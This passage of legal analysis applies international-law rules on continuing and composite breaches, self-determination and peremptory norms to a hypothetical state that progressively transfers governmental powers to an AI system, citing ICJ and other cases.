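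State R could use the same approach and explain each transfer separately: tax officials were slow, procurement was corrupt, staff were expensive. If a judge accepted every explanation before looking at the whole, nothing would be left to combine into a breach. The claimant should answer that these explanations concern purpose. Such explanations mattered in the racial discrimination case because the Convention covers only distinctions based on certain grounds, such as race or ethnic origin, whereas self-determination contains no such condition.

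Two judges disagreed with parts of the result over effects and proof, and both also discussed the measures one at a time. Sebutinde, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sebutinde*, agreed with the Court that police measures had affected Crimean Tatars disproportionately, but thought this amounted to racial discrimination. She argued that a measure can have more than one objective and that a minority's political views may be inseparable from its ethnic identity. In an opinion that the International Court of Justice (2024) published with the judgment, Fausto Pocar argued that a claimant who proves an adverse effect on a protected group should not have to disprove every innocent explanation, and that the state should have to show that the measure had a legitimate aim and was proportionate. If a court applied that rule to self-determination, State R would have to justify the loss of control, and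 its savings on salaries might not be enough.

Both judges also criticised the Court's treatment of Russia's ban on the Mejlis, the executive body of the Crimean Tatars. The elected assembly, the Qurultay, remained legal, and the majority was not convinced that the ban had deprived the wider population of representation. Pocar replied that the Convention covers measures that impair a right as well as those that destroy it. Sebutinde pointed out that the two bodies did different work. State R will say that its parliament survives. The claimant can use these opinions to argue that people can lose much of what an assembly did for them even if it survives, but the majority's view favours State R.

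The Court did find a breach in how Russia ran the school system in Crimea after 2014. United Nations observers had reported a "rapid decline" there in schools that taught in Ukrainian. The Convention gives no general right to education in a minority language, and the Court accepted that states have broad discretion over the language of instruction, but it held that the ban on racial discrimination can limit changes to existing schooling. The claimant can cite this to show that a state may have a wide choice of systems and still breach its obligations by how it moves from one to another.

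The judgment also shows what evidence a claimant would need. The Court required "convincing" evidence. It accepts reliable statistics but does not require them, and it prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. It gives particular attention to statements in which a state admits facts unfavourable to it. Press articles can support other evidence but cannot prove a fact on their own. News reports like those about Albania and the United Arab Emirates would therefore not be enough against State R. An internal memo from 2032 in which officials complained that they had two minutes per case would carry considerable weight. Because Ukraine had no access to Crimea, the Court was willing to infer facts more freely, but Ukraine still failed to prove its case on the violence. A claimant should therefore not expect the Court to overlook missing evidence because State R was secretive.

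### Cumulative harm in the climate opinion

Climate change is the clearest example of serious harm that builds up from mostly lawful acts. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), which deals with emissions from a vast number of sources over many decades, the International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies even when the conduct is diffuse. A state breaches that duty by failing to exercise due diligence (paragraph 409), not by emitting greenhouse gases as such.

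The Court therefore did not need to add up emissions until the total became unlawful. It also did not accept that a state can escape responsibility because others contributed to the same harm. In paragraph 429, it said that it is scientifically possible to determine each state's share of global emissions, past and present. An injured state would still have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the damage it suffered.

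All six transfers are acts of State R, so the claimant has to divide responsibility between states only in Variant C. There, the opinion would help the claimant answer an argument by State R that State S's company was to blame, because each state would be responsible for its own failure.

### Would a duty to prevent loss of control work better?

A similar duty for AI would oblige a government to take reasonable care that its people do not lose control of the state. One careless decision could be enough to breach it, so a claimant would not have to prove a series of steps or identify the one that completed it. Before the staff cut of 2032, for example, State R could easily have worked out that the remaining 150 officials would have two minutes for each decision. Going ahead without that calculation, or ignoring its result, could breach the duty.

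Under the climate opinion, due diligence depends on what a state knows and can do, and includes assessing the environmental impact of its activities. For State R, comparable diligence might mean an independent assessment before every transfer, a trained reserve of officials, and regular trials in which those officials take the work back from the AI.

The wording of the duty would matter a great deal. According to the International Court of Justice, a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually happens. By contrast, the treaty on terrorist financing requires states to cooperate in prevention by taking all practicable measures, and a state can breach it even if nobody proves that terrorist financing took place. A duty of the first kind would help State R's people only after they had lost control, while a duty to take practicable measures could apply in 2029. The claimant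 would have to say which measures were missing. Ukraine lost on this part of its case partly because it did not name specific steps that Russia should have taken to prevent private people from financing terrorism.

Due diligence requires effort but does not guarantee a result. State R could commission assessments, consult the public, train its reserve and still end up with a system that nobody can overrule. It would then have a good defence to a claim of lack of care, even though its people had lost as much as before.

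More importantly, no general duty of this kind exists. States and courts developed the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm over many decades, but there is no comparable practice on keeping a people in control of its own government. The closest equivalent is the Council of Europe's AI convention. Article 5 protects democratic institutions, and Article 16 requires parties to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This comes close to a duty of care, but it binds only states that have joined.

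A court could also try to derive the duty from an existing right. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* does this with the right to life, and a claimant could try the same with the right to political participation in Article 25 of the Covenant. The climate opinion gives some support for this approach, because the Court applied human rights treaties to a danger that their drafters had hardly considered. But the Court could also draw on a large body of environmental law, and State R's claimant could not.

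If State R has joined the AI convention, a claim based on lack of care is simpler than one based on Article 15, and the claimant should include it. If State R has not joined, the duty of care is mainly a proposal for new law.

### A national limit on giving powers away

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a problem much closer to State R's. Since the 1950s, German parliaments have repeatedly approved treaties that moved powers to what is now the European Union, and each transfer was lawful. Members of parliament and other citizens challenged the next one, the Treaty of Lisbon, arguing among other things that it would leave the Bundestag, their elected parliament, with too little to decide.

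In its Lisbon judgment of 30 June 2009, the Court accepted that the German constitution sets a limit. The right to vote for the Bundestag would lose its meaning if the Bundestag no longer had tasks and powers of substantial political weight. The Court named five areas in which a democratic state must keep enough room to decide for itself: criminal law, the use of force by the police and the army, basic decisions on taxes and spending, social policy, and culturally important matters such as family law and education.

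The Court looked at what powers the Bundestag would have left. It did not ask whether the treaties formed a series, and it did not need to find a decisive one. On this approach, earlier transfers count because they have reduced the powers that remain, even though those transfers stay lawful. The claimant's main argument takes this approach, and the judgment shows that judges can apply it without a precise numerical limit. State R has transferred control of its whole budget, which falls within one of the five areas. Its benefit system matters less, because an AI that decides individual claims may still be applying rules that parliament made.

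The Lisbon Treaty allowed European governments to move from unanimous to majority voting in some areas without a new treaty, unless a national parliament objected within six months. The Court held that this right to object was not an adequate substitute for approval, and that Germany could agree to such a change only after its parliament had passed a law. State R's budget rule of 2031 has the same fault in a stronger form, since the AI's budget takes effect unless 200 members object.

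State R would point out that the Court upheld the treaty itself and found fault only with the German law on parliament's role in European affairs. The Bundestag still had enough power after half a century of transfers. The Court also stressed that Germany could leave the Union, and State R can say that its people can also take their powers back, although with more difficulty.

The judgment rests on the German constitution and binds no other state. The list of five areas does not appear in the constitution's text, and a court elsewhere might choose different areas. The judgment also gives State R a possible argument in Variant B, because the Court said that the German people could decide to give up the country's sovereign statehood and join a European federal state. But the people would have to decide exactly that question directly, and State R's voters decided six smaller questions instead.

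## Pleading a continuing breach under Article 14, and dating the breach

A court that finds State R in breach must also decide when the breach began and whether it continues. The dates affect which treaties apply, how much State R owes and whether it has anything to stop. Under Article 15, a breach could run from one of the early transfers. The claimant can more simply plead under Article 14 that State R breaches its obligation every day it keeps the 2033 amendment in force. This plea does not require the claimant to treat the transfers as a series.

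### Acts that end and acts that continue

Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a breach by an act that is not continuing occurs when the state performs the act, "even if its effects continue". If police beat a prisoner on Monday and he is in pain until Friday, the breach occurs on Monday, though his lasting pain may increase what the state owes him. A breach by a continuing act lasts for as long as the act goes on and remains contrary to the obligation. If police hold the prisoner unlawfully from Monday to Friday, the breach lasts five days.

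The Commission's commentary gives examples of continuing acts, such as unlawfully detaining a foreign official, occupying another state's territory and maintaining colonial domination by force. Another example, keeping laws in effect that conflict with the state's treaty obligations, is close to State R's situation.

The same kind of event can be a completed breach or a continuing one, depending on the obligation and the facts. If a state expropriates a farm by legal process, the expropriation is complete when ownership passes. But if soldiers occupy the farm while the farmer still owns it, the breach may continue until they leave.

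Four cases show how much can depend on the difference:

- In *Phosphates in Morocco* (1938), the Permanent Court treated the mines department's decision of 1925 as a finished act, so later events could not bring Italy's complaint within the Court's post-1931 jurisdiction.
- In *Rainbow Warrior* (1990), France had agreed to keep two of its agents on a Pacific island for three years after French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand. It let them leave early, and an arbitral tribunal held that the failure to return them was a continuing breach, which ended when the three years ran out.
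- In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey was still violating a Cypriot woman's property rights by keeping her from her land in northern Cyprus. The exclusion dated from Turkey's invasion in 1974, long before Turkey accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1990.
- In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), a woman had lost her legal status as an Indian when she married in 1970, six years before Canada accepted the Human Rights Committee's jurisdiction. The Committee could not judge the original loss, but it found that the law's continuing impact violated her rights as a member of a minority.

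State R would rely on *Phosphates*, in which the Court looked for the "definitive act which would, by itself, directly involve international responsibility" (quoted in Cristian De Fazio's comment for the Cambridge International Law Journal, *Composite and Continuous Breaches of International Law*). If State R had accepted a court's jurisdiction only for acts after 1 January 2032, it could argue that the definitive act, if there was one, was the budget transfer of 2031, and that the staff cut and the amendment merely followed from it.

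Under a separate paragraph of Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event happens, and the breach lasts as long as the event does. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States, and according to the Commission, the breach lasted as long as the pollution did. But the breach of a duty to keep a document secret need not continue once a newspaper has printed the document, because the duty may then serve no purpose.

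A duty to prevent people from losing control of their government would be more like the duty in *Trail Smelter*, because restoring control would still be worthwhile years later. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, State R's failure to adopt the required measures could instead be a breach from the day the treaty bound it.

### Keeping the 2033 amendment in force

If the amendment conflicts with State R's obligations, the breach continues from the day the amendment took effect until its repeal. The claimant does not have to prove that a plan, policy or common effect connects the amendment to any other act. The earlier transfers are still relevant as facts, because they are the reason a rule about voting deprives people of control over so much of the government.

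State R could reply that adopting the amendment was one act, finished on the day parliament voted, and that everything since has been an effect of that act. It would compare the amendment to an expropriation that transfers ownership of a farm. The comparison is weak because the new owner can keep the farm without any further act by the state, whereas the amendment works only because State R's institutions apply it whenever members try to take a power back.

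*Lovelace* supports the claimant here better than *Loizidou* does. In *Loizidou*, Turkey argued that the 1985 constitution of the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus had expropriated the land, but the European Court refused to give that constitution legal effect because international bodies had declined to treat the territory as a state. Nobody disputes that State R is a state or that its amendment is valid in domestic law. In *Lovelace*, Canada's law was also valid in domestic law, and its continued application was still a breach.

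State R has a better argument about timing. According to the Commission, passing a law may not be a breach by itself, especially if the state can apply the law without violating its obligation. State R could say that the amendment harms nobody until a majority tries to take a power back and fails. On that argument, if 170 members voted in 2036 to reclaim the budget and the amendment blocked them, the breach would begin in 2036 rather than 2033.

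The claimant could cite *Norris v. Ireland* (1988), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Ireland's criminal ban on homosexual acts violated David Norris's right to private life because he had to live under its threat, even though the authorities had never prosecuted him. Members of State R's parliament likewise have to take the four-fifths rule into account before anyone calls a vote, and many will not spend months on a proposal that 61 colleagues can block. State R also cannot apply the rule in a way that is compatible with its obligation, because a proposal with 239 votes always fails. A court could therefore date the breach from 2033, though a failed vote would make the case much easier to prove.

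The staff cut of 2032 is harder to classify. State R would say that the cut was a completed act and that the shortage of officials is its effect. But under Article 25 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Human Rights Committee expects elected representatives to actually exercise governmental power. That duty applies every year, including the years after the cut. If State R needs more officials to meet it and does not train them, the omission continues.

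A similar argument applies to the transfers of 2027, 2028 and 2029. State R joined the Covenant only in 2030, so adopting them could not breach it. But State R still applies those laws after 2030, and the Committee said in *Lovelace* that it could consider earlier events whose effects "themselves constitute violations" after the relevant date. A claimant can therefore ask whether the whole arrangement, as State R maintains it in 2034, leaves people in control. This suits the view that self-determination protects a condition. It also avoids the problem that, under Article 15, acts from before 2030 cannot form part of a series that breaches the Covenant.

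If the amendment alone breaches the obligation, the claimant needs only Article 14. Pleading Article 15 as well would only make the earlier steps part of the breach rather than background, and give the breach an earlier starting date. An earlier date could increase what State R owes, since the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal said that a breach's seriousness and length have considerable bearing on reparation. But the claimant would also have to provide the extra proof that Article 15 requires.

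The claimant would also need Article 14 for the years after 2033. Under Article 15, a composite breach lasts for as long as the acts in the series "are repeated" and remain contrary to the obligation. State R makes no further transfers after the amendment, so it could argue that any composite breach ended in 2033 and that only the effects remain. The Commission says composite acts give rise to continuing breaches, but it also measures the length of those breaches by the series, so State R could still make this argument. The claimant's safest answer is that maintaining the amendment is itself continuing conduct.

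In Variant B, the voters' consent probably protects the first five transfers, so Article 15 would be of little use to the claimant, who would do better to argue only that the amendment has been a continuing breach since 2033. In Variant C, the claimant could compare State S's influence with the Commission's example of maintaining colonial domination by force, although State S acts through a company and a contract. If State S does dominate State R's government, its breach would begin with the signing of the contract and last as long as the domination does.

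### How far back a composite breach reaches

Under Article 13, an act breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds the state when the act occurs, so a breach cannot be dated to before the obligation took effect. The Commission illustrates this with claims from the 1850s, made after British authorities had seized American ships carrying slaves or freed the captives aboard. The umpire held Britain responsible for the earlier incidents because he considered the slave trade lawful at the time. He rejected the later claims because, in his view, all civilised nations had since prohibited the trade. The result is repugnant to a modern reader, but judges still apply the law in force at the time of the act. The Commission applies this rule even to new peremptory norms, which do not make earlier conduct wrongful.

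A composite breach does not exist until the state takes the step that completes it. Until then, the Commission says, the status of the first act is "equivocal". Once the state takes the completing step, the breach dates back to the first act in the series. The Commission reasons that the prohibition would be less effective if a state were responsible only from the moment it crossed the threshold.

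Under Article 13, the breach covers a shorter period if the obligation began to bind the state after the series had started. The first act after the obligation took effect then counts as the first act of the series. Courts may still consider earlier acts for other purposes, such as establishing the factual background or proving intent.

The dates for State R therefore depend on the completing step and the obligation.

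| Plea | When the breach is complete | Start under custom | Start under the Covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, amendment alone | 2033 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Article 15, amendment as completing step | 2033 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Article 15, budget as completing step | 2031 | 2027 | 2031, but with only one act |

If the amendment completes the breach, a judge in 2034 would find that State R had been in breach of custom since 2027, even though a judge in 2032 would have found no breach. The Covenant claim goes back only to the 2031 budget transfer, because that was the first transfer after State R joined the treaty.

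If the budget transfer completes the breach, the customary claim still dates from 2027, but a claimant could bring it two years earlier. The staff cut and the amendment would prolong the breach and make it worse. Under the Covenant, the budget transfer would be both the first act and the completing step, so there would be no series. The claimant would have to show that the transfer was itself unlawful in the circumstances of 2031, which would be an ordinary breach of the Covenant, or wait at least until the staff cut of 2032 to bring a composite claim under it.

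The claimant should probably leave the 2028 procurement transfer out of the series, which would change none of these dates. If the claimant also left out the tax and benefit transfer, the breach under customary law would start in 2029, when AI began to draft government bills.

The 2027 date is the least secure in the table. It requires a court to accept that customary law protects a people from its own government, and that the rule concerns an aggregate of conduct. Both propositions are doubtful. If the court accepted them, the breach would cover four more years than under the Covenant, from a period when parliament could still reverse everything.

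A court might also decide that custom did not limit a people's own government until, say, 2030. Article 13 would then exclude the first three transfers from the customary claim as well. The claimant would reply that the right of self-determination is old and that the court is merely applying it to new technology. The Commission accepts that the interpretation of a treaty can develop over time, as long as a court does not hold a state to an obligation that did not yet bind it. It is harder to tell a new interpretation from a new obligation in custom, because states change customary rules through practice and seldom record the date.

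### A series that begins before the critical date

In November 2024, the International Court of Justice (2024) considered a series of acts, some of which came too early for the claim. In *Azerbaijan v. Armenia*, a case under the same convention on racial discrimination as *Ukraine v. Russia*, Azerbaijan accused Armenia of a long campaign of ethnic cleansing against Azerbaijanis. Armenia had joined the Convention on 23 July 1993, but Azerbaijan did not join until 15 September 1996. Armenia objected to claims about the period between those dates.

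The Court upheld the objection. Armenia had been bound throughout that period, but it owed its duties to the other parties to the Convention, and Azerbaijan was not yet one of them. Every party has an interest in compliance with some of the Convention's obligations, but that did not change the result. The Court also thought it would be unequal to let Azerbaijan sue over that period, since Armenia could not have sued Azerbaijan over it.

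Azerbaijan argued in the alternative that the campaign was a continuing or composite act that began before September 1996 and went on afterwards, so the International Court of Justice could judge all of it. The Court answered in paragraph 62 that, if it later found such an act, Armenia would be responsible to Azerbaijan for the actions and omissions after the critical date. The Court could consider earlier facts if they were relevant to the later conduct. It left the question of whether there was a campaign to the next stage of the case.

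Dire Tladi, a South African judge, agreed that the critical date was September 1996 but objected strongly to paragraph 62. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Tladi*, Tladi (2024) argues that a state is responsible for a breach, not for the individual actions that make it up. He reasons that if actions before and after a date form one breach, a court cannot put the later ones within its jurisdiction and treat the earlier ones as background. He gives the example of a campaign of genocide that crosses the critical date. The acts after that date might be too few to amount to genocide on their own, so a court that split the series could find no breach.

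Tladi allows for a narrower reading, in which paragraph 62 excludes only acts that had already ended and were never part of a continuing breach. He hopes this reading will prevail, but thinks the Court more likely meant to exclude every act before the date. If so, he says, the Court has in effect removed continuing wrongful acts from international law.

The idea of taking earlier facts into account appears in the Commission's commentary on Article 15 as well as its commentary on Article 13, which states the general rule. The Commission had therefore already accepted that a series could lose its early acts in this way. Tladi goes too far in arguing that the idea comes from the Article 13 commentary and has no place in cases under Articles 14 and 15.

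His argument about the facts of the case is stronger. The Commission was writing about an obligation that did not exist when the conduct began, whereas Armenia's obligation existed from 1993, though Azerbaijan did not yet have the right to invoke it. There is a good argument that joining a treaty late should limit what a claimant can recover without changing what the other state did.

In the CILJ comment, De Fazio largely sides with Tladi and cites *Société Générale v. Dominican Republic* in support, but the passage he quotes does not quite support him. The tribunal said that, if a wrongful act continues across the critical date, the treaty applies to "the acts and omissions that occur after its effective date". Paragraph 62 makes much the same point.

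The disagreement would matter if the state suing State R had joined the Covenant late. Suppose it joined in December 2032, after the budget transfer and the staff cut. On Tladi's approach, a series that began in 2031 and ended with the amendment would be one breach, and a court with jurisdiction could judge all of it. If the majority meant what Tladi fears, the budget transfer and staff cut would be background and only the amendment would count, so there would be no series to which Article 15 could apply.

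Even Tladi's approach would probably not bring the transfers of 2027 to 2029 into the Covenant claim. He accepts that treaties do not apply retroactively, and State R was not bound by the Covenant in those years. His argument concerns a state that already had the obligation.

The claimant's main argument works on either approach, because it already treats the earlier transfers as facts. A judge who may consider that parliament had lost control of the budget and that only 150 officials remained can understand the amendment's effect. This is another reason to plead the continuing breach first and the composite one in the alternative. The claimant should also keep the two pleas separate. The International Court of Justice remarked that Azerbaijan had not made clear whether it was alleging continuing or composite acts, and said that the answer depends on the obligation and the circumstances of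 the case.

The Court may never explain paragraph 62, because the two states could end the litigation. Vesti.az's *В Ереване вновь заговорили об отказе от судебных претензий к Азербайджану* (2026) reports that Lilit Makunts, who heads the Armenian prime minister's office, said both sides might withdraw their cases after signing a final peace agreement.

### The objection from legal certainty

Backdating strengthens State R's complaint that counting lawful acts is unfair. If a government asks in 2027 whether its new tax system is lawful, the only accurate answer under Article 15 is that it depends partly on what the government does later.

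Article 13 does not help State R if the obligation already bound it in 2027. The article protects states from new law, but here State R's own conduct changed. Similarly, under many countries' tax laws, a visitor who stays for 183 days can become a resident for the whole tax year, including the weeks when she reasonably considered herself a visitor. She can avoid this by leaving before then, and State R could have avoided a similar result by stopping early.

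The visitor, however, knows the number in advance. The right of self-determination sets no number, and this is the serious part of the objection. State R can reduce the uncertainty by keeping enough trained officials and letting an ordinary majority take powers back, so that its decisions stay easy to reverse, but it cannot know exactly how easy reversal must be.

Backdating the breach also has a narrower effect than State R's complaint suggests. As Tladi says in a different context, a state is responsible for the breach, not for each act within it. If the AI system correctly refused a benefit claim in 2028, that refusal does not become wrongful in 2033. The composite breach is the people's loss of control, and the tax system is one part of it.

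Foreign suppliers also have some protection. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful. A government that supplied State R with tax software in 2027 could hardly have known about an amendment six years later, but it would find it harder to plead ignorance if it renewed the contract in 2034.

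If a judge still finds backdating unfair, the claimant can drop it and ask for a finding that the breach began in 2033, using the earlier transfers only as evidence of what the amendment did. State R would then not be responsible for anything it did before the law clearly forbade the result, though the law's clarity would still be in dispute. The claimant would lose only some years of reparation and would keep its complaint about the present arrangement.

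### The objection that the claim comes too late

In 2029 an ordinary majority in State R's parliament could have reversed every transfer, and the ministries still had the staff to take over the work. By 2034 neither is true. If the breach is complete only in 2033, no claim is available until a remedy has become most difficult.

The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case (1997) makes this problem worse. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. After Hungary abandoned its part, Czechoslovakia began works on its own territory in November 1991 to divert the river, and dammed it in October 1992. The International Court of Justice held that the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia actually diverted the river. Until then, Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the works, and the works did not "predetermine the final decision to be taken".

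State R would describe its first five transfers as preparation of this kind. None forced parliament to adopt the amendment, and parliament could have repealed any of them by an ordinary vote. A claimant who sued in 2031 would therefore be complaining about something that might never happen.

The claimant can use the same test to argue for an earlier date, because preparation that settles the final decision may itself be a breach. The staff cut is the best candidate. State R would say that the final decision was the vote on the amendment, which remained free. The claimant would say that the test is whether people could still take back control in practice. The staff cut had made that impossible for the next several years, because even a unanimous parliament could not have replaced 3,850 experienced officials at once. The Commission calls these matters "questions of judgement and degree", so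 the claimant would need good evidence about training times and the state of the ministries in 2032.

The claimant could also argue that the budget transfer completed the breach in 2031. A remedy would have been easy then, since the officials were still in their jobs and 151 members could presumably have repealed the budget law. But State R would cite the same facts to show that the people had not lost control.

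This tension comes from the obligation rather than from the rules on dates. If self-determination protects a people's real ability to change how it is governed, a state does not violate it while change remains easy. Placing the completing step earlier therefore gives the claimant more time but makes the breach harder to prove. A claim under Article 25 of the Covenant is less affected, because a court could find that handing over the whole budget left elected representatives with too little power in 2031, even if they could later regain that power.

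Only a duty to take preventive measures, such as the one in the AI convention, really avoids the difficulty, because a claimant could invoke it in 2029 without predicting how the series of transfers would end. The convention's duty helps only if State R has joined the convention by then.

A late claim can still be useful, because State R must stop a continuing breach however long ago it began. But delay affects what a court is likely to order. When the Court ruled on the Danube in 1997, the river had been running through the new canal for almost five years. The Court told the two sides to negotiate and did not order anyone to dismantle the works. A claimant against State R should therefore act as soon as parliament adopts the amendment, while the remaining 150 officials can still train their successors.

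## Showing a serious breach of a peremptory norm

Even if a court finds that State R has been in breach since 2033, the claimant must prove two more things to show a serious breach under Article 40 of the ILC Articles. The obligation must arise under a peremptory norm, and State R's failure to fulfil it must be gross or systematic. Ignoring a fishing treaty for thirty years is a systematic failure, but the treaty is not a peremptory norm. If a police officer tortures one prisoner, the state breaches a peremptory norm, but a single case may be neither gross nor systematic.

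### How lawyers identify a peremptory norm

The International Law Commission (2022) adopted conclusions on identifying peremptory norms and recommended that the General Assembly take note of them and annex them to a resolution. The Assembly could not agree on a response at its next session and postponed the matter. A year later, a draft resolution of the UN General Assembly (2023) took note of the Conclusions and the range of governments' comments on them. A claimant should therefore present the Conclusions as expert guidance, not as rules that states have approved.

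Maurizio Arcari's article on the 2024 Palestine opinion, *Divisive Jus Cogens Reloaded* (2024), explains the method for identifying a peremptory norm. Under Conclusion 4, the norm must belong to general international law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. States as a whole must also accept that the norm allows no derogation, a criterion taken from the Vienna Convention. Conclusion 6 distinguishes this from accepting the norm as law, because a government may accept a rule as law and still believe that states can agree to depart from it.

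Conclusion 7 requires the support of "a very large and representative majority of States", but not of every state. The Commission adds in its commentary that the support must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures, so counting states is not enough.

The Conclusions end with an annex of eight norms: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture; the basic rules of humanitarian law; and the right of self-determination. The annex helps a claimant less than it appears to, because the Commission explained that it had not applied its own method to the list, which only illustrates norms it had called peremptory in earlier work. Arcari finds this paradoxical and reports that several governments wanted the Commission to drop the list. Israel and the United States contested the entry on self-determination.

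The Commission's earlier work adds little evidence. Its 2001 commentary on Article 26 named self-determination among the norms that are "clearly accepted and recognized" as peremptory, citing *East Timor* (1995). In that case, the International Court of Justice accepted that states owe respect for the right *erga omnes*, meaning to the international community as a whole, but did not call the right peremptory. A claimant who relies on the annex therefore has the Commission's opinion, which carries weight, but still needs evidence of what states accept.

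State R's lawyers would also ask which rule the claimant wants to call peremptory. The claim needs a rule that forbids a government from depriving its own people of control over the state. The best support for such a rule is in a treaty rather than custom, so the claimant may fail on the first criterion, before the court considers whether the rule allows derogation. Even if the claimant met that criterion, governments that hold no competitive elections are unlikely to have accepted such a rule as non-derogable.

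### What the Court said in paragraph 233

Until 2024 the International Court of Justice had called self-determination an essential principle and an obligation *erga omnes*, but never a peremptory norm. In paragraph 233 of the Palestine opinion, it said the right is a peremptory norm "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". It gave no reasons for calling the right peremptory and did not explain the reference to occupation. State R is not under occupation, so the claimant needs to know whether that reference limits the norm or merely describes the case before the Court.

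Dire Tladi, the Commission's special rapporteur for the 2022 Conclusions, offers the reading most helpful to the claimant. *Declaration of Judge Tladi* calls the qualification "rather unclear". He understands the Court to have confirmed the peremptory status of the one element at issue, a people's right not to have a foreign occupation impede its self-determination, so other elements may be peremptory too. He compares the prohibition of aggression, which can be peremptory without implying that the wider prohibition on the use of force is not.

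Tladi also argues that states overwhelmingly accept the right as peremptory. No government questioned that status in its comments on the final ILC Articles in 2001. Of the 86 states that commented on the 2022 Conclusions, only Israel, the United States, Estonia, the United Kingdom and Morocco did so. By his count, statements on behalf of more than 100 states in the Palestine proceedings described the right as peremptory, and he says no participant opposed them.

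Arcari replies that the majority must be representative as well as large, and that the five objectors come from an important sector of the international community. He adds that several states in the Palestine proceedings held a very flexible view of the right. Fiji, for example, called the right relative and wanted it balanced against other rights, including Israel's security.

Arcari's first point is not very strong. A representative majority needs supporters from every region and legal tradition, and the five objectors do not leave any region without supporters. Ireland, a western European state with a common-law system, was among the states that called the right peremptory. If the most powerful states had to agree, the Commission could have said so.

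His point about flexible views is a bigger problem for the claimant, because states can agree on the name of a right and disagree about what it contains. India did not question the right's peremptory status in 2001, but said that the right did not include secession. The statements in the Palestine proceedings concerned a people under occupation, and three international organisations made some of them on behalf of their members, many of which belong to more than one of the three. None of these figures shows that governments think international law sets absolute limits on how they may reorganise their own administration. Silence is also weak evidence of acceptance, and more than half of the UN's members did not comment in 2022.

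Three other judges connect the peremptory norm with foreign rule. *Declaration of Judge Xue* agrees with the Court "but with a nuance". She thinks the principle has become peremptory for peoples under colonialism, alien subjugation and foreign domination. Because occupation is by definition foreign domination, she bases the norm on this established law and not on the special circumstances of Israel's occupation.

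Gómez Robledo (2024), in *Separate opinion of Judge Gómez Robledo*, makes a similar argument from resolution 1514, the General Assembly's 1960 declaration on ending colonial rule. In his view, a prolonged foreign occupation becomes alien domination in the sense of that resolution. He also traces the right to Principle VII of resolution 1541, the source of the claimant's argument that a people must remain free to change its mind. That connection is useful, but he mentions the principle as part of the law of decolonisation and does not extend it to a people's own government.

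Gómez Robledo also makes an argument that does not depend on foreign rule. In earlier opinions, the Court had told all states not to recognise or assist a situation created by a breach of self-determination, and he infers from this that the right already ranked above ordinary rules. A claimant could adopt this reasoning, but those opinions concerned a wall in occupied territory and the unfinished decolonisation of Mauritius.

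*Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* gives the narrowest judicial reading. She describes self-determination in its full form as "broad and indeterminate", with external and internal aspects, and says it could most clearly count as peremptory in the context of decolonisation. Any occupation, even a lawful one, temporarily denies a people some of its self-determination. She therefore thinks the Court meant the features that make this occupation resemble foreign domination: its length, annexation through permanent control, and the suppression of self-determination over decades.

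Arcari warns that paragraph 233 could produce self-determination "à la carte", a right that is peremptory in some cases but not others. He imagines a people whose own government practises systematic racial discrimination. The right of self-determination would apply, but it would not be peremptory without foreign occupation, so the government might claim that it could delay the exercise of the right or attach conditions to it. Tladi's reading avoids that result, but Arcari thinks it leaves the scope of the norm unpredictable, which he finds hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of peremptory norms as universally applicable.

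Arcari's example is less alarming than it first appears, because racial discrimination and apartheid themselves breach peremptory norms. State R's people have no second peremptory norm to rely on, so their case is a better test of his worry.

In September 2024, the General Assembly responded to the opinion with a resolution that again called the right peremptory "in such a situation of foreign occupation" (quoted in Arcari), rather than using wider language. Because the resolution concerned Palestine, its wording does not prove that states reject a wider norm, but it does not help the claimant.

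### State R and its foreign contractor

| Reading of paragraph 233 | State R | Variant C, with a company that State S controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tladi | Open; the claimant must prove this element's status separately | Open, but closer to the element the Court recognised |
| Xue | Outside the contexts she names | Peremptory if State S dominates State R |
| Gómez Robledo | Support only from his argument about consequences | Peremptory if State S's control amounts to alien domination |
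| Cleveland | Outside the context in which the status is clearest | Possible if the control is lasting and suppresses self-determination |
| Arcari | Doubtful | Uncertain, because the status would vary by case |

No judge decided whether the right is peremptory against a people's own government. On the present evidence, State R has the better argument. The claimant can argue that a right should not lose its peremptory status because the ruler is a compatriot, and that the Commission's annex lists the whole right without qualification. But the first point concerns what the law should protect and the second concerns how experts have described it, while under the 2022 method, peremptory status depends on what states accept.

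Variant C is much stronger, although relying on a foreign supplier does not by itself amount to foreign rule. If the contract runs for one year, State R keeps copies of the software and data, and another company could take over within months, the dependence is ordinary trade. The case is different if the contract runs for thirty years, the systems operate only in State S, and State S has twice threatened to switch them off unless State R changed its budget. State S would then decide matters that belong to State R's people, and could do so for a generation. On Xue's reading, a court could call this foreign domination without extending the peremptory norm to a new kind of ruler.

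Cleveland's reading would require more. Israel controls territory with soldiers, whereas State S controls computers under a contract, and State R's government could at least try to leave the arrangement. The claimant would need to show that leaving is impossible in practice, for example because no other supplier could pay pensions on time. Even then, a judge might say that economic pressure falls under the rule against intervention in another state's affairs and does not amount to alien subjugation.

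The judges also disagree about how much depends on peremptory status. When the Court set out the duties of other states, it referred to obligations *erga omnes*. Tladi criticises this because he thinks those duties follow only from the breach of a peremptory norm. Cleveland thinks the Court was right and did not need its statement in paragraph 233 to reach its result. If she is right, State R's people could obtain some of the same consequences by proving an obligation *erga omnes*, even if they lost on peremptory status. A careful claimant would plead both grounds.

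### Gross or systematic failure

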